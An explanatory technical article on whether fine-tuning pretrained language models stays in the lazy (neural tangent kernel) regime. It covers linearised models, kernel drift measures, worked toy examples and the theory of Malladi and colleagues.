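# Is language model fine-tuning lazy? The kernel regime, feature learning and stages in post-training

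## What do "lazy" and "feature-learning" mean for a pretrained model?

Developers first pretrain a language model by training a neural network to predict missing or upcoming words across a very large body of general text. They then fine-tune it by continuing training from the resulting weights on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as classifying film reviews, following instructions or refusing certain requests. Post-training includes everything developers do to a model after pretraining, and most of it is fine-tuning. The weights at which fine-tuning starts are called the pretrained point, written θ0.

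*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a way to fine-tune a model without updating every weight. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + sBA. If W is m × n, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is much smaller than m or n. The constant s is the adapter scale, usually α/r, where α is a chosen setting. One of the two thin matrices starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model. Hu and colleagues report that for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method reduces the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and memory use by a factor of three.

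Whether developers train all the weights or only an adapter, fine-tuning can either change the features the network learned in pretraining or keep them and combine them differently.

### The linearised model and its kernel

Let f(x; θ) be a number that the network computes from an input x with weights θ. In a language model there are many such numbers, and the analyst picks the relevant ones. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use the scores that the model assigns to answer words such as "great" and "terrible" when a review is followed by a blank to fill. As long as the weights stay close to θ0, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the output:

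f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ⟨∇f(x; θ0), θ − θ0⟩

The right-hand side is the linearised model, which is the pretrained output plus the inner product of the gradient at θ0 with the change in the weights. It is linear in the weight change but can still be a very complicated function of x, because the gradient ∇f(x; θ0) depends on x through the whole pretrained network. Here the gradient is the feature vector of x, with one entry per weight.

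The empirical neural tangent kernel (empirical NTK) compares two inputs by the inner product of their feature vectors:

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ0), ∇f(x′; θ0)⟩

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on x′ moves the output at x. A large value means the two inputs share many influential weights, so learning about one carries over to the other.

Gradient descent on the linearised model turns into a classical statistical method, and the derivation is short. Take training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with targets y₁, …, yₙ, and let the loss be half the sum of squared errors. With very small steps, the weights move according to

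dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θ0)

Now take the inner product of both sides with ∇f(x; θ0). The left side becomes the rate at which the output at x changes, and on the right the gradients appear only in pairs, as kernel values:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The weights have dropped out. On the training inputs this is a linear differential equation for the vector of errors e, namely de/dt = −Ke, where K is now the n × n matrix of kernel values. Its solution is e(t) = exp(−Kt) e(0), so each eigenvector of K (each mode) decays at a rate set by its eigenvalue. If K is invertible the training errors go to zero, and the output at a new input x ends at

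f∞(x) = f(x; θ0) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f0)

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, and f0 lists the pretrained outputs on the training inputs. This is kernel regression on the pretrained model's errors. The final prediction is the pretrained output plus a weighted sum of corrections, and the kernel fixes the weights of that sum before training begins.

Language-model training seldom uses squared error or plain gradient descent. Malladi and colleagues show that the argument still holds with a different loss, with the derivative of the loss replacing the error. For the early steps of Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, they derive a modified kernel that uses the signs of the gradient entries.

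A run is in the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime, when the real network behaves like this linear one throughout. Malladi and colleagues require that each change in the output match its first-order approximation and that the gradients stay approximately what they were at θ0. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the gradients change substantially during training, and the kernel drifts far from its starting value. One can still compute the kernel at any moment of such a run, as *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) points out. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the drift tends to be useful because the kernel evolves towards the function the network has to learn, so the network can need much less data when the initial kernel suits the task badly. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós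 and colleagues, 2024) treats lazy and rich as the two ends of a spectrum and measures a run's position on it by how much the kernel changes.

### Width, then scale

The kernel entered deep learning theory through the study of untrained networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied fully connected networks with random Gaussian weights and let the number of neurons per layer grow without limit. They proved that, in this limit, the kernel at the start of training does not depend on the random draw of the weights and stays constant during training. They also trained finite four-layer networks for 200 steps, and the kernel visibly grew at width 500 but barely changed at width 10,000.

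*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that almost any smooth model can be made lazy by multiplying its output by a large constant α, so laziness is not specific to very wide networks. After this scaling, the weights need to move only a distance of order 1/α to produce the same change in output, and the gradients barely change over so short a distance. Chizat and colleagues proved that, for a model whose output starts at zero and a fixed training time, the gap between the scaled network and its linearised version also shrinks in proportion to 1/α. Very wide networks are lazy because the usual way of initialising them implicitly introduces a large scale.

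They also gave a criterion that one can evaluate before training. For squared loss, a run is lazy if

κ = ‖f0 − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² ≪ 1

where Df is the first derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights and D²f the second derivative, both taken at the start. In words, the distance to the target must be small compared with how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, after allowing for how fast that response itself changes. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so a run with a large κ may turn out lazy anyway.

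Chizat and colleagues doubted that laziness explains the success of deep learning. They trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once normally and once with α = 10⁷ to force the lazy regime. Accuracy on held-out images fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for one architecture (VGG-11) and from 91.0% to 56.7% for another (ResNet). Other methods with fixed features did much better than the lazy networks, at 82% to 84%. Part of the shortfall came from optimisation, since the lazy networks did not even fit their training data. But all of these networks started from random weights, so the lazy versions relied on gradients that no data had shaped. A pretrained model differs most in that its training data has already shaped its gradients.

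Even for wide, randomly initialised networks, the match with kernel regression can be poor in practice. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) list the conditions for equivalence, including infinite width, an infinitesimal learning rate and unlimited training time. They then trained networks 10,000 neurons wide on simulated regression problems. The networks' prediction error was about three times that of kernel regression with most versions of the corresponding kernel (roughly 0.2 against 0.063). The comparison favours the kernel, because Liu and colleagues generated the data from one of the kernels under test. They also stopped training after 3,000 or 6,000 passes over the data, so part of the gap may be due to unfinished training. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a network is lazy just because it is large.

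### Two runs of a two-weight network

The smallest network that shows both regimes has two weights and one output, f = ab. Kunin and colleagues analyse a slightly larger version, in which b is a vector that multiplies the input. The gradient of f with respect to (a, b) is (b, a), so the kernel is a single number, a² + b². If the two weights start equal, gradient descent with small steps keeps them equal, because it conserves a² − b², and the kernel then equals 2f.

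Suppose training has to raise the output from f0 to f0 + 1. The table shows two runs, one starting from f0 = 100 and one from f0 = 0.01.

| | Start at 100 | Start at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 101 | 1.01 |
| Each weight, start and end | 10 → 10.05 | 0.1 → 1.005 |
| Kernel, start and end | 200 → 202 | 0.02 → 2.02 |
| Criterion κ at the start | 0.005 | 50 |
| Linearised model's output at the final weights | 100.998 | 0.191 |

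The function changes by the same amount in both runs, but only the second run is feature learning. In the first, the kernel grows by 1% and the linearised model predicts the final output to within 0.003. In the second, the kernel grows to 101 times its initial value and the linearised model accounts for less than a fifth of the increase in the output.

A kernel needs at least two inputs to have a direction, because with one input it is a single number that can only change in size. Take the version f = a(w·x), with a two-entry weight vector w, and the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). By the formula of Kunin and colleagues, with equal learning rates, the kernel matrix is a²I + wwᵀ. Suppose a starts at 0.1 and w at (0.1, 0), and the network is trained towards the function that returns the second entry of x. At the start, the kernel value of the first input with itself is 0.02 and that of the second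 is 0.01. By the end, a is 1, w is (0, 1), and the two values are 1 and 2. The kernel has grown by a large factor, and it has also moved towards its target, in the sense that the network now responds more to the input that matters for the task.

### Which of the two runs does fine-tuning resemble?

The two runs in the table could be consecutive stages in training one network. If training starts at f = 0.01 and continues until the output reaches 100, the kernel grows from 0.02 to 200, which is a great deal of feature learning. Training for one further unit is then lazy. Pretraining plausibly resembles the first stage and fine-tuning the second. When fine-tuning starts, the model already produces sensible outputs for many tasks, so the distance to the target may be short, and its outputs already respond strongly to its weights. Both make κ small. Malladi and colleagues give a similar intuition,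 that a network already decent at the task needs only a mild adaptation.

The analogy has limits, however. If the network at f = 100 has a target of 300, its kernel triples during training and the run is no longer lazy. Whether a run is lazy therefore depends on its starting point, target and training procedure together, not just on the size of the pretrained network. A fine-tuning dataset that calls for slightly sharper sentiment judgements may correspond to a change of one unit, while one that calls for behaviour the model hardly ever produced in pretraining could correspond to a change of two hundred. A language model also has a huge number of outputs, which may not all respond strongly to the weights, so some directions of change may resemble the first run while others in the same model resemble the second.

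The mathematics does not settle this either. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the network and its linearised version, but the bound grows with the square of the number of training steps. A bound tight enough to guarantee that a run is lazy after 100 steps is therefore 10,000 times looser after 10,000 steps. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues assumes that training starts from random weights, which is not the case when fine-tuning a pretrained model. Laziness therefore has to be measured. Malladi and colleagues did this on 14 language tasks and found kernel behaviour consistently on some but not on others.

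### Features learned before, features changing now

For a pretrained model, "lazy" means that fine-tuning doesn't change the learned features, not that the model has none. The kernel at θ0 is built from gradients of the pretrained network, so everything pretraining put into the weights also shapes the kernel. A lazy fine-tuning run may therefore succeed entirely because of features learned in pretraining.

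*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) builds a simple model on this division. A network first learns features on one task, then the resulting kernel is frozen and only the output layer is trained on a second task, which reduces fine-tuning to kernel regression. In that setting, feature learning during pretraining always helps transfer, although the most extreme form performs badly when pretraining data is limited.

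A sharper separation comes from Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They study diagonal linear networks, in which each input dimension has its own small chain of weights, much like a row of separate f = ab networks. They train on one task, reset the output weights to a chosen scale, train on a second task, and work out exactly which solution the second phase selects among all those that fit the data. Depending on the scale of the initial weights, they find two different kinds of lazy fine-tuning:

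- In the lazy regime that depends on pretraining, fine-tuning picks the solution that minimises Σᵢ βᵢ² / |βᵢ(pre)|, where βᵢ is the new coefficient on dimension i and βᵢ(pre) is the coefficient from pretraining. Using a dimension that had a pretrained coefficient of 1 costs a hundred times less than using one that had 0.01.
- In the lazy regime that ignores pretraining, fine-tuning minimises the plain sum Σᵢ βᵢ². Every dimension costs the same, and pretraining might as well not have happened.

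Feature-learning runs also differ in how much they depend on pretraining. Some find a sparse solution from scratch, with no bias towards the dimensions pretraining used, while others reuse the pretrained dimensions but still select among them. Anguita and colleagues prove that a network cannot have both the strongest dependence on pretraining, which requires lazy fine-tuning, and the strongest bias towards sparse solutions, which requires that the pretrained features have no influence. More reuse improves generalisation when the new task uses the same dimensions as the old one, but when it needs only a small subset of them, some further feature learning is worth the loss of reuse.

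They tested the theory in practice on an image network, pretrained on 98 classes of the CIFAR-100 photograph set and fine-tuned on the remaining two, with fifty random choices of the pair. Initialising the early layers with smaller weights improved generalisation in fine-tuning, as the theory predicts, though the ordering of individual settings was not always consistent. The theory covers diagonal linear networks, which are very different from language models, and it resets the output weights before fine-tuning, which prompt-based language-model fine-tuning does not do. These differences do not affect the conceptual point that whether a run uses pretrained features is a separate question from whether it changes them, so a test of one does not answer the other.

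The word "feature" causes further confusion. In much research on the internals of language models it means a pattern in the activations of hidden neurons, but here it means the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Activations can change while these gradients stay nearly fixed. Jacot and colleagues remark that as networks get wider, each hidden neuron's activation changes less during training, but the combined effect of these changes is still large enough for the lower layers to learn. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the claim that the lazy regime has no feature learning and proposes a definition under which features evolve there even at infinite width. This disagreement is largely about vocabulary. If features are defined as gradients, they stay nearly fixed in a lazy run by definition, and finding altered activations after fine-tuning does not by itself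 show that the run left the lazy regime.

### Why stages depend on the answer

Whether fine-tuning is lazy or feature-learning bears on whether post-training goes through stages. A stagewise transition is a plateau followed by a rapid change in the loss, the network's internal structure or its behaviour. Kunin and colleagues associate the lazy regime with exponential learning curves and the rich, or feature-learning, regime with sigmoidal ones, where training stays near a saddle point of the loss before moving quickly away. Some researchers explain grokking, in which a network generalises only long after it has fitted its training data, as a shift from the lazy regime to the rich one.

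If fine-tuning is lazy, the kernel at the pretrained point and the initial errors determine the whole course of training, so there is little that could switch on partway through. A handful of checkpoints would then give a fair picture of the training between them, and a reported sudden change in a fine-tuned model would need an explanation outside the kernel account. If fine-tuning reshapes the features, checkpoints before and after a transition may differ in kind, so it is worth looking for when the transition happens.

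## How can one tell whether a fine-tuning run stayed lazy?

A lazy run has to agree with the linearised model in several respects. Researchers can check four of them, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. **Accuracy.** Kernel regression with the empirical NTK does as well on held-out inputs as the fine-tuned network.
2. **Outputs.** The linearised model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, gives the same outputs as the fine-tuned network.
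3. **Kernel.** The empirical NTK is nearly the same after training as before.
4. **Trajectory.** The network's outputs follow the path that the kernel predicts throughout training.

### Matching accuracy

A lazy run ends close to the kernel-regression solution, so the fine-tuned network and kernel regression should be about equally accurate. If kernel regression is much less accurate, that is evidence that the run was not lazy.

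Agreement in accuracy between kernel regression and fine-tuning proves much less. It means the pretrained gradients are good enough to solve the task, but fine-tuning may have solved it differently. Malladi and colleagues call comparable accuracy necessary but not sufficient for lazy training. On their AG News task (sorting news articles by topic), kernel regression was consistently successful, yet the network fine-tuned with Adam did not behave like its linearised model. Their explanation is that training with a very small learning rate could have solved the task, but a larger rate gave the best accuracy and led to more complex dynamics.

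Accuracy is also a poor way to tell kernels apart. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a kernel that describes untrained wide networks had an average error of 0.0634, compared with 0.0629 for the matching neural tangent kernel. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on a fifth of the inputs.

Even when kernel regression falls short of fine-tuning, the gap can be hard to interpret, because the regression's performance depends on its own settings. Malladi and colleagues searched over the regularisation strength and the weight given to the pretrained output, and they suspect that a non-standard solver caused some weak results for one of their Adam kernels.

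### The linearisation gap

The second check puts the fine-tuned weights into the first-order expansion around θ0. The difference between the result and the network's real output is the linearisation gap. This check takes relatively little compute, because software can calculate the required inner product in one pass per input, without storing a gradient or building a kernel matrix. In *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), "NTK regime" means that the linear approximation holds, which is what this check tests.

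*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) uses a second version of the gap, which compares the network's outputs with those of a linearised model trained separately to its own weights. This version measures whether linear training would have produced the same function, while the version at the fine-tuned weights measures whether the network is linear between its starting and final weights.

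A small gap can hide a noticeable change in the kernel. Take a single training input with gradient g, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the output. A small step cg along the gradient changes the output by c‖g‖² to first order, and the linearised model misses a further ½c² gᵀHg. Relative to the change in output, the gap is

½c · gᵀHg / ‖g‖²

The new gradient is g + cHg, so the kernel value ‖g‖² grows by a relative amount of

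2c · gᵀHg / ‖g‖²

which is four times larger. For bigger steps the ratio is no longer exactly four, but the direction is the same. In the two-weight network f = ab with equal weights, when the linearised model accounts for 90% of the change in output, the kernel has already grown by 49%. When it accounts for half, the kernel has grown ninefold.

### Why small weight movement proves little

How far the weights moved is not enough to tell whether a run stayed lazy, because that distance has to be compared with how quickly the gradients change. Near θ0 the gradient changes by about its own size over a distance of ‖Df‖/‖D²f‖, and fitting the targets requires a movement of about ‖f0 − y‖/‖Df‖. Dividing the required movement by the first distance gives the criterion κ of Chizat and colleagues.

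In the two-weight network, the lazy run raises the output from 100 to 101 and moves the weights a total distance of 0.07. Raising the output from 0.0001 to 0.0009 moves them only 0.028, but the kernel grows ninefold.

Fine-tuning can also move a language model's weights less without bringing the model closer to its linear approximation. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight model, using low-rank adapters and a penalty that pulls the weights back towards θ0. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, a moderate penalty cut the weight movement from 2.52 to 0.70, but the gap to the separately trained linear model rose from 2.79 to 3.33. Only much stronger penalties brought the gap below its original value, and the strongest also lowered accuracy by about two points. These figures come from one snapshot of training, so the rise may be partly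 noise, but they don't support judging laziness only by how far the weights moved. The upper bound that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove for the gap depends on how fast the gradients can change near θ0 as well as on that distance.

### Measuring kernel drift

The kernel check compares the empirical NTK matrices computed on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning. This directly tests whether the kernel that governs learning changed, but only on the sampled inputs. The difference between the two matrices is hard to summarize in one number.

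Suppose there are two training inputs, and the kernel's modes are their sum and their difference, with eigenvalues 100 and 1. The matrix then has 50.5 on the diagonal and 49.5 off it. During fine-tuning the eigenvalues become 100 and 10, so the entries become 55 and 45. The cosine similarity, which treats each matrix as one long vector, is

(100·100 + 1·10) / (√(100² + 1²) · √(100² + 10²)) = 0.996

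By this measure the kernel has hardly changed, but the network now learns the weak mode ten times faster. If training stopped at time 0.1, 90% of the error along that mode would remain under the original kernel, compared with 37% if the new kernel had been in place from the start.

The table sets this change beside a different one, in which the whole kernel triples.

| Measure | (100, 1) → (100, 10) | (100, 1) → (300, 3) |
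|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.996 | 1 |
| Size of the change relative to the original norm | 0.09 | 2 |
| Average relative change per entry | 0.09 | 2 |
| Speed-up of the strong and the weak mode | 1 and 10 | 3 and 3 |

The first three measures all miss the faster weak mode, because the strong mode dominates every entry of the matrix. The tripled kernel has a perfect cosine but large values on the two size measures. Whether it counts as drift depends on what one wants to know. Tripling speeds up all the modes equally, so the network learns the same things in the same order, only sooner. But the first-order expansion at θ0 may still be badly wrong. For example, the two-weight run from 0.01 to 1.01 is far from lazy, yet its cosine stays at exactly 1 because its kernel is a single positive number.

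*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the cosine similarity stays above 1 − ε throughout training, the dynamics equal those of the original kernel on a stretched time axis, plus a perturbation. The bound on the perturbation is proportional to the norm of the whole kernel times √(2ε)/(1 − ε). In the example above, the bound allows a change of about 9, which is small next to 100 but nine times the weak eigenvalue. Even a cosine of 0.99 allows a perturbation of about 14% of the kernel's norm, so the theorem guarantees little about modes much weaker than that.

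Such weak modes are common. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalue of their fine-tuning kernels was almost always close to zero. Small eigenvalues also change during training, at least in networks trained from random weights. In *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022) trained four kinds of image classifier, and in three of them the smallest eigenvalue started near zero and grew.

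A per-mode measure handles this better. For each eigenvector v of the original kernel K, with eigenvalue λ, the measure is vᵀK′v / λ, where K′ is the kernel after training. It is 1 if the mode's speed is unchanged and 10 for the weak mode in the example. The amount of initial error along v also matters, since speeding up a mode that the task does not need has no effect. However, dividing by a tiny λ amplifies any error in the estimated kernel.

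### Following the whole trajectory

Chizat and colleagues call training lazy if the optimisation paths of the network and its linearised model, which always start out close, stay close until training stops. One can check this by training the linearised model alongside the network, with the same batches and learning rate, and comparing their outputs on held-out inputs at many checkpoints.

Comparing the network and its linearised model only at the end of training can miss a large difference in how they got there. If the linearised model can fit the training data, both end at the same training outputs. In the two-weight run from 0.01 to 1.01, the network halves its error in 2.3 units of time and the linearised model takes 35, though both finish at 1.01. In the run from 100 to 101, the two halving times differ by about 0.3%.

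Following the outputs throughout training is therefore the most direct check of whether learning goes through stages, and also the most laborious. Malladi and colleagues compare the network only before and after fine-tuning, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues report the gap at one step. Wang and colleagues follow a run over time, but they track the kernel's cosine similarity, not the outputs.

### The cost of the kernel

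Computing an exact kernel requires one gradient for every output of every example. With N examples and O outputs, the kernel matrix has NO rows and NO columns. Mohamadi and colleagues calculate that storing it for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, takes over 1.8 terabytes. A language model has one output per vocabulary item, often tens of thousands, at every position. A single gradient of a model with eight billion weights fills 32 gigabytes at four bytes per weight.

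Researchers save on all three counts:

- **Fewer examples.** Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used 32 training inputs, which took 33 seconds on one task where fine-tuning took 187. A 32 × 32 matrix has at most 32 modes, however many the full dataset has.
- **Fewer weights.** Wang and colleagues took gradients only for the low-rank adapter, about 0.5% of the full gradient in Llama-3-8B, and then compressed them with a random projection, which approximately preserves inner products. The error of such a projection scales with the lengths of the gradients, so it can swamp the weak modes. In the example above, a 2% error on entries near 50 is as large as the weak eigenvalue.
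- **Fewer outputs.** Malladi and colleagues kept only the scores of the label words. Mohamadi and colleagues instead add up all the outputs, divide by √O and take one gradient of the sum, which cuts memory by a factor of O².

Mohamadi and colleagues prove that the kernel computed from their scaled sum of outputs approximates the full kernel at random initialisation, and that the relative error shrinks as one over the square root of the width. Intuitively, the last layer's weights are random, so the scaled sum has the same distribution as any single output. The proof does not cover trained networks, though in their image experiments the two kernels' predictions became more alike as training progressed.

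The argument is weaker for a pretrained language model. Wang and colleagues use the unscaled sum and defend it by showing that gradients of different outputs are nearly orthogonal, with similarities below 0.02. But the number of cross terms grows with the square of the number of outputs, so small similarities of the same sign can add up to more than the terms one wants to keep. The sum is also a problem if the outputs are logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the sum but not the probabilities.

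### Outputs, optimisers and thresholds

Whether a run looks lazy can depend on which output is used to compute the kernel. Logits are the natural choice because the loss acts on them, and the margin between two fixed answer words works equally well because it is a difference of two logits. The margin against the strongest competing word has a kink wherever that competitor changes. The loss is a poor choice because its gradient is the logits' gradient multiplied by the derivative of the loss, which shrinks as the model becomes confident. When the probability of the right answer rises from 0.5 to 0.99 on two examples, the loss-based kernel value between them falls by a factor of 2,500, even in a perfectly linear model.

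Evaluating the linearised model at the fine-tuned weights works as a check for any optimiser, because the result does not depend on how training reached those weights. Kernel regression and the predicted trajectory assume a particular update rule, so for Adam they need the sign-based kernel.

Finally, the definition of kernel behaviour includes no numerical thresholds, so Malladi and colleagues chose their own and urge readers to look at the underlying data. They counted a run as linear if the linearised model recovered at least half of the accuracy gain. They counted its features as fixed if the kernel entries changed on average by less than twice their original size, so a kernel that grew to 2.5 times its original size would still pass. With thresholds this loose, the check that is stronger in theory can be weaker in practice, and several of their runs pass the kernel check but fail the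 linearisation check.

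## Why might fine-tuning from a pretrained model be nearly linear?

The original neural tangent kernel theory describes networks whose features never change, while developers fine-tune pretrained models to reuse what pretraining produced. The theory therefore seems, at first, the wrong tool for explaining fine-tuning.

### The objection from transfer

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a LessWrong post, makes this objection. In a very wide network with random weights, each of N neurons feeds the output through a weight of size about 1/√N. To change the output by 1, training only has to change each neuron's activation by about 1/√N, because N contributions of 1/√N × 1/√N add up to 1. With 10,000 neurons, each activation moves by about 0.01, and at infinite width none moves, so a neuron that detects cars would have to exist before training, which is extremely unlikely.

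The same reasoning limits transfer. If the kernel K never leaves its random starting value, pretraining can change only the function from which fine-tuning starts. Call this function f_pre, and let f_pre(X) list its values on the fine-tuning inputs. The kernel-regression formula then splits into two parts:

f∞(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f_pre(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f_pre(X)]

The first part is what the network would have learned from the new data alone. The bracket is what remains from pretraining where the new examples do not determine the network's output.

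Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are unrelated under the kernel, and pretraining has set the output to 1 on both. The new task needs −1 on both, but x₁ is the only fine-tuning example. Kernel regression changes the output on x₁ to −1 but leaves the output on x₂ at 1, which is twice as far from the target as an untrained network's output of 0. The post's author concedes in the comments that this is transfer, but only the minimal amount possible.

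The objection is correct about the kernel at random weights, but the empirical NTK at θ0 already reflects what pretraining learned. Suppose pretraining has built a feature that responds equally to x₁ and x₂. The kernel value between the two inputs then equals the value of each with itself, so the same formula moves the output on x₂ from 1 to −1 along with the output on x₁, and one example now corrects both. Malladi and colleagues were motivated by a similar result in image recognition, where kernel regression with pretrained gradients came within six percentage points of the accuracy of fine-tuning.

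Computing the kernel at θ0 answers the objection, but the usual proof that the kernel stays fixed no longer applies, because it assumes random weights. The post relies on work by Greg Yang and Edward Hu, who showed that infinitely wide networks can learn features if the initial weights and learning rates scale with width in the right way. If pretraining happens under such a scaling, we still need to explain why fine-tuning the same network would not keep changing its features.

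### When the pretrained model nearly solves the task

Malladi and colleagues base their explanation on the size of the model's initial error. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on one example is the gradient of the output, ∇f, multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which they call the output derivative, χ. For the squared loss, χ is the error f − y (up to a constant). For the usual classification loss, if the model gives the correct answer probability p, the derivative with respect to that answer's score is −(1 − p). In both cases, χ is close to zero when the model is already right.

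A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηχ∇f, so the step shrinks with χ. Let g be the gradient of the output and H its matrix of second derivatives, and suppose both stay about the same size while χ gets smaller. For the example used in the step:

- The output changes by −ηχ‖g‖² to first order, and the linearised model misses ½η²χ²gᵀHg. The relative error is therefore proportional to χ.
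- The gradient changes by −ηχHg, which is also proportional to χ.

As χ goes to zero, the change in output becomes linear and the gradients stop changing. These are the two conditions for the lazy regime.

When a model hardly changes, even a poor linear approximation of the change can have a small absolute error. Malladi and colleagues therefore divide both the real change and its linear prediction by the largest χ in the dataset before comparing them.

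The remaining step is to argue that χ is small. They define a task as natural if χ at the pretrained point goes to zero on every example as the width of the pretrained model goes to infinity. They motivate this by noting that a prompt turns the task into filling in a blank, which RoBERTa, the model they use, learned to do in pretraining. They assume that wider models fill blanks better and that an infinitely wide one would do so perfectly.

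Their theorem states that fine-tuning on a natural task with a prompt satisfies both conditions in the infinite-width limit. The proof uses Tensor Programs, Yang's framework for writing a network's computation and training as a sequence of simple operations and tracking how each quantity scales with width. Unlike the classical theory, it covers models that learned features during pretraining. It requires the network to be stable, meaning its output does not grow with width, and non-trivial, meaning training can change its output. The setup excludes transformers that use the same matrix for input and output words, as many language models do.

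The prompt matters because it lets the model answer with scores it already computes, such as those for "great" and "terrible". The older method attaches a new output layer with random weights. These weights are unrelated to the labels, so with two classes the model gives each a probability near one half. χ then stays near one half however wide the network is, so the task can never be natural. A badly chosen prompt can have a similar effect.

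### How much the naturalness assumption grants

For squared loss, the naturalness assumption is that the distance to the target, one factor in the criterion κ of Chizat and colleagues, goes to zero as the width grows. This already gives much of the conclusion. The proof must still show that the other factors do not blow up, which takes substantial work for a transformer. But in the limit the pretrained model already fits the target, so the theorem describes only a vanishingly small correction.

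The assumption is also doubtful for many ordinary datasets, because it has to hold on every example. A mislabelled example never satisfies it, and χ on that example grows as the model improves. Ambiguous examples are a problem too, because pretraining rewards accurate probabilities. If one writer in ten would fill a blank with "terrible", a perfect model gives that word a probability of 0.1 at any width.

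Malladi and colleagues propose a check that can be done without any fine-tuning: comparing the average χ of two models that differ only in width. They could not find such a pair, so they compared RoBERTa-base (width 768) with RoBERTa-large (width 1,024), which also has more layers. The larger model's average was lower on four of nine tasks, higher on three and the same on two. The values ranged from 0.25 to 0.56, and a model that gave both answer words equal probability would have 0.5. So these models start far from the limit that the theorem describes.

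χ also does not correctly separate the tasks that show kernel behaviour from those that do not. In their experiments with RoBERTa-base, a paraphrase task with an average χ of 0.56 (MRPC) usually showed kernel behaviour, while an opinion task with an average of 0.38 (MPQA) usually did not. If fine-tuning on the paraphrase task is nearly linear, it is probably not because the model had almost solved the task before fine-tuning.

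The theorem also gives no rate, so we can't use it to work out how wide a network must be for the linearised model to be accurate to within 10%, or to show that the approximation is accurate for any particular model. It is useful because it identifies a mechanism and predicts that fine-tuning with a good prompt should be more linear than fine-tuning with a new output layer.

### Early training with Adam

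Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Early in training, with a small learning rate, each weight's gradient changes little from step to step, so the ratio is close to +1 or −1. Adam then behaves like SignGD, which moves every weight by the same amount η in the direction that lowers the loss.

The kernel for SignGD follows from the same steps as before. The sign of the loss gradient is the sign of χ times the sign of each entry of ∇f, so a lazy step on the example x′ changes the output at x by

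−η · sign(χ) · ⟨∇f(x; θ0), sign(∇f(x′; θ0))⟩

The inner product is the asymmetric SignGD kernel. Unlike the ordinary kernel, its value can change when the two inputs are swapped. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) at x and (0.1, −0.1) at x′. The ordinary kernel value is 0.2 whichever input is used for training. The SignGD kernel value is 3 − 1 = 2 for training on x′ and measuring at x, but 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 for training on x and measuring at x′.

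Kernel regression is harder to solve with an asymmetric kernel, so Malladi and colleagues also test a symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients. In the example, its value is 0. The derivation supports only the asymmetric kernel.

The sign function also affects the argument for laziness. Plain gradient descent takes small steps when the error is small, but SignGD uses only the sign of χ, so its steps are as large for a nearly correct model as for a badly wrong one. Malladi and colleagues therefore assume that the fine-tuning learning rate equals the pretraining rate multiplied by a factor proportional to the largest χ in the dataset. They support this by noting that the best learning rates for fine-tuning are smaller than those for pretraining. For Adam, the theorem's conclusion that fine-tuning is lazy depends partly on this assumption about the learning rate, and the theorem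 doesn't cover fine-tuning a natural task at a high rate.

The derivation also assumes one example per step, and its reduction to SignGD holds only early in training. With larger batches, the optimiser takes the sign of a sum of gradients, which is not the sum of their signs. Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel describes Adam in general when the batch is large.

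### Keeping the weights near the pretrained point

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues make no assumption that the model has nearly solved the task. They rely instead on their penalty for moving away from θ0, and minimise

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖²

Let E be the size of the initial error on the training data. Let L bound how fast the outputs change with the weights, and let L′ bound how fast the gradients change, within some radius r of θ0.

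The bound on weight movement has a short proof. Gradient descent with very small steps never raises the penalised loss, and at the start the penalty is zero, so the error never exceeds E. The gradient of the squared error is then at most 2LE, while the penalty pulls back with a strength of λ times the distance w from θ0. So w grows at a rate of at most 2LE − λw, which gives

w(t) ≤ 2LE · (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

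The penalty keeps the weights within 2LE/λ of their starting point. Without it, this bound would be 2LEt, which grows indefinitely with t. If λ is at least 2LE/r, the weights also stay inside the region where L and L′ are valid.

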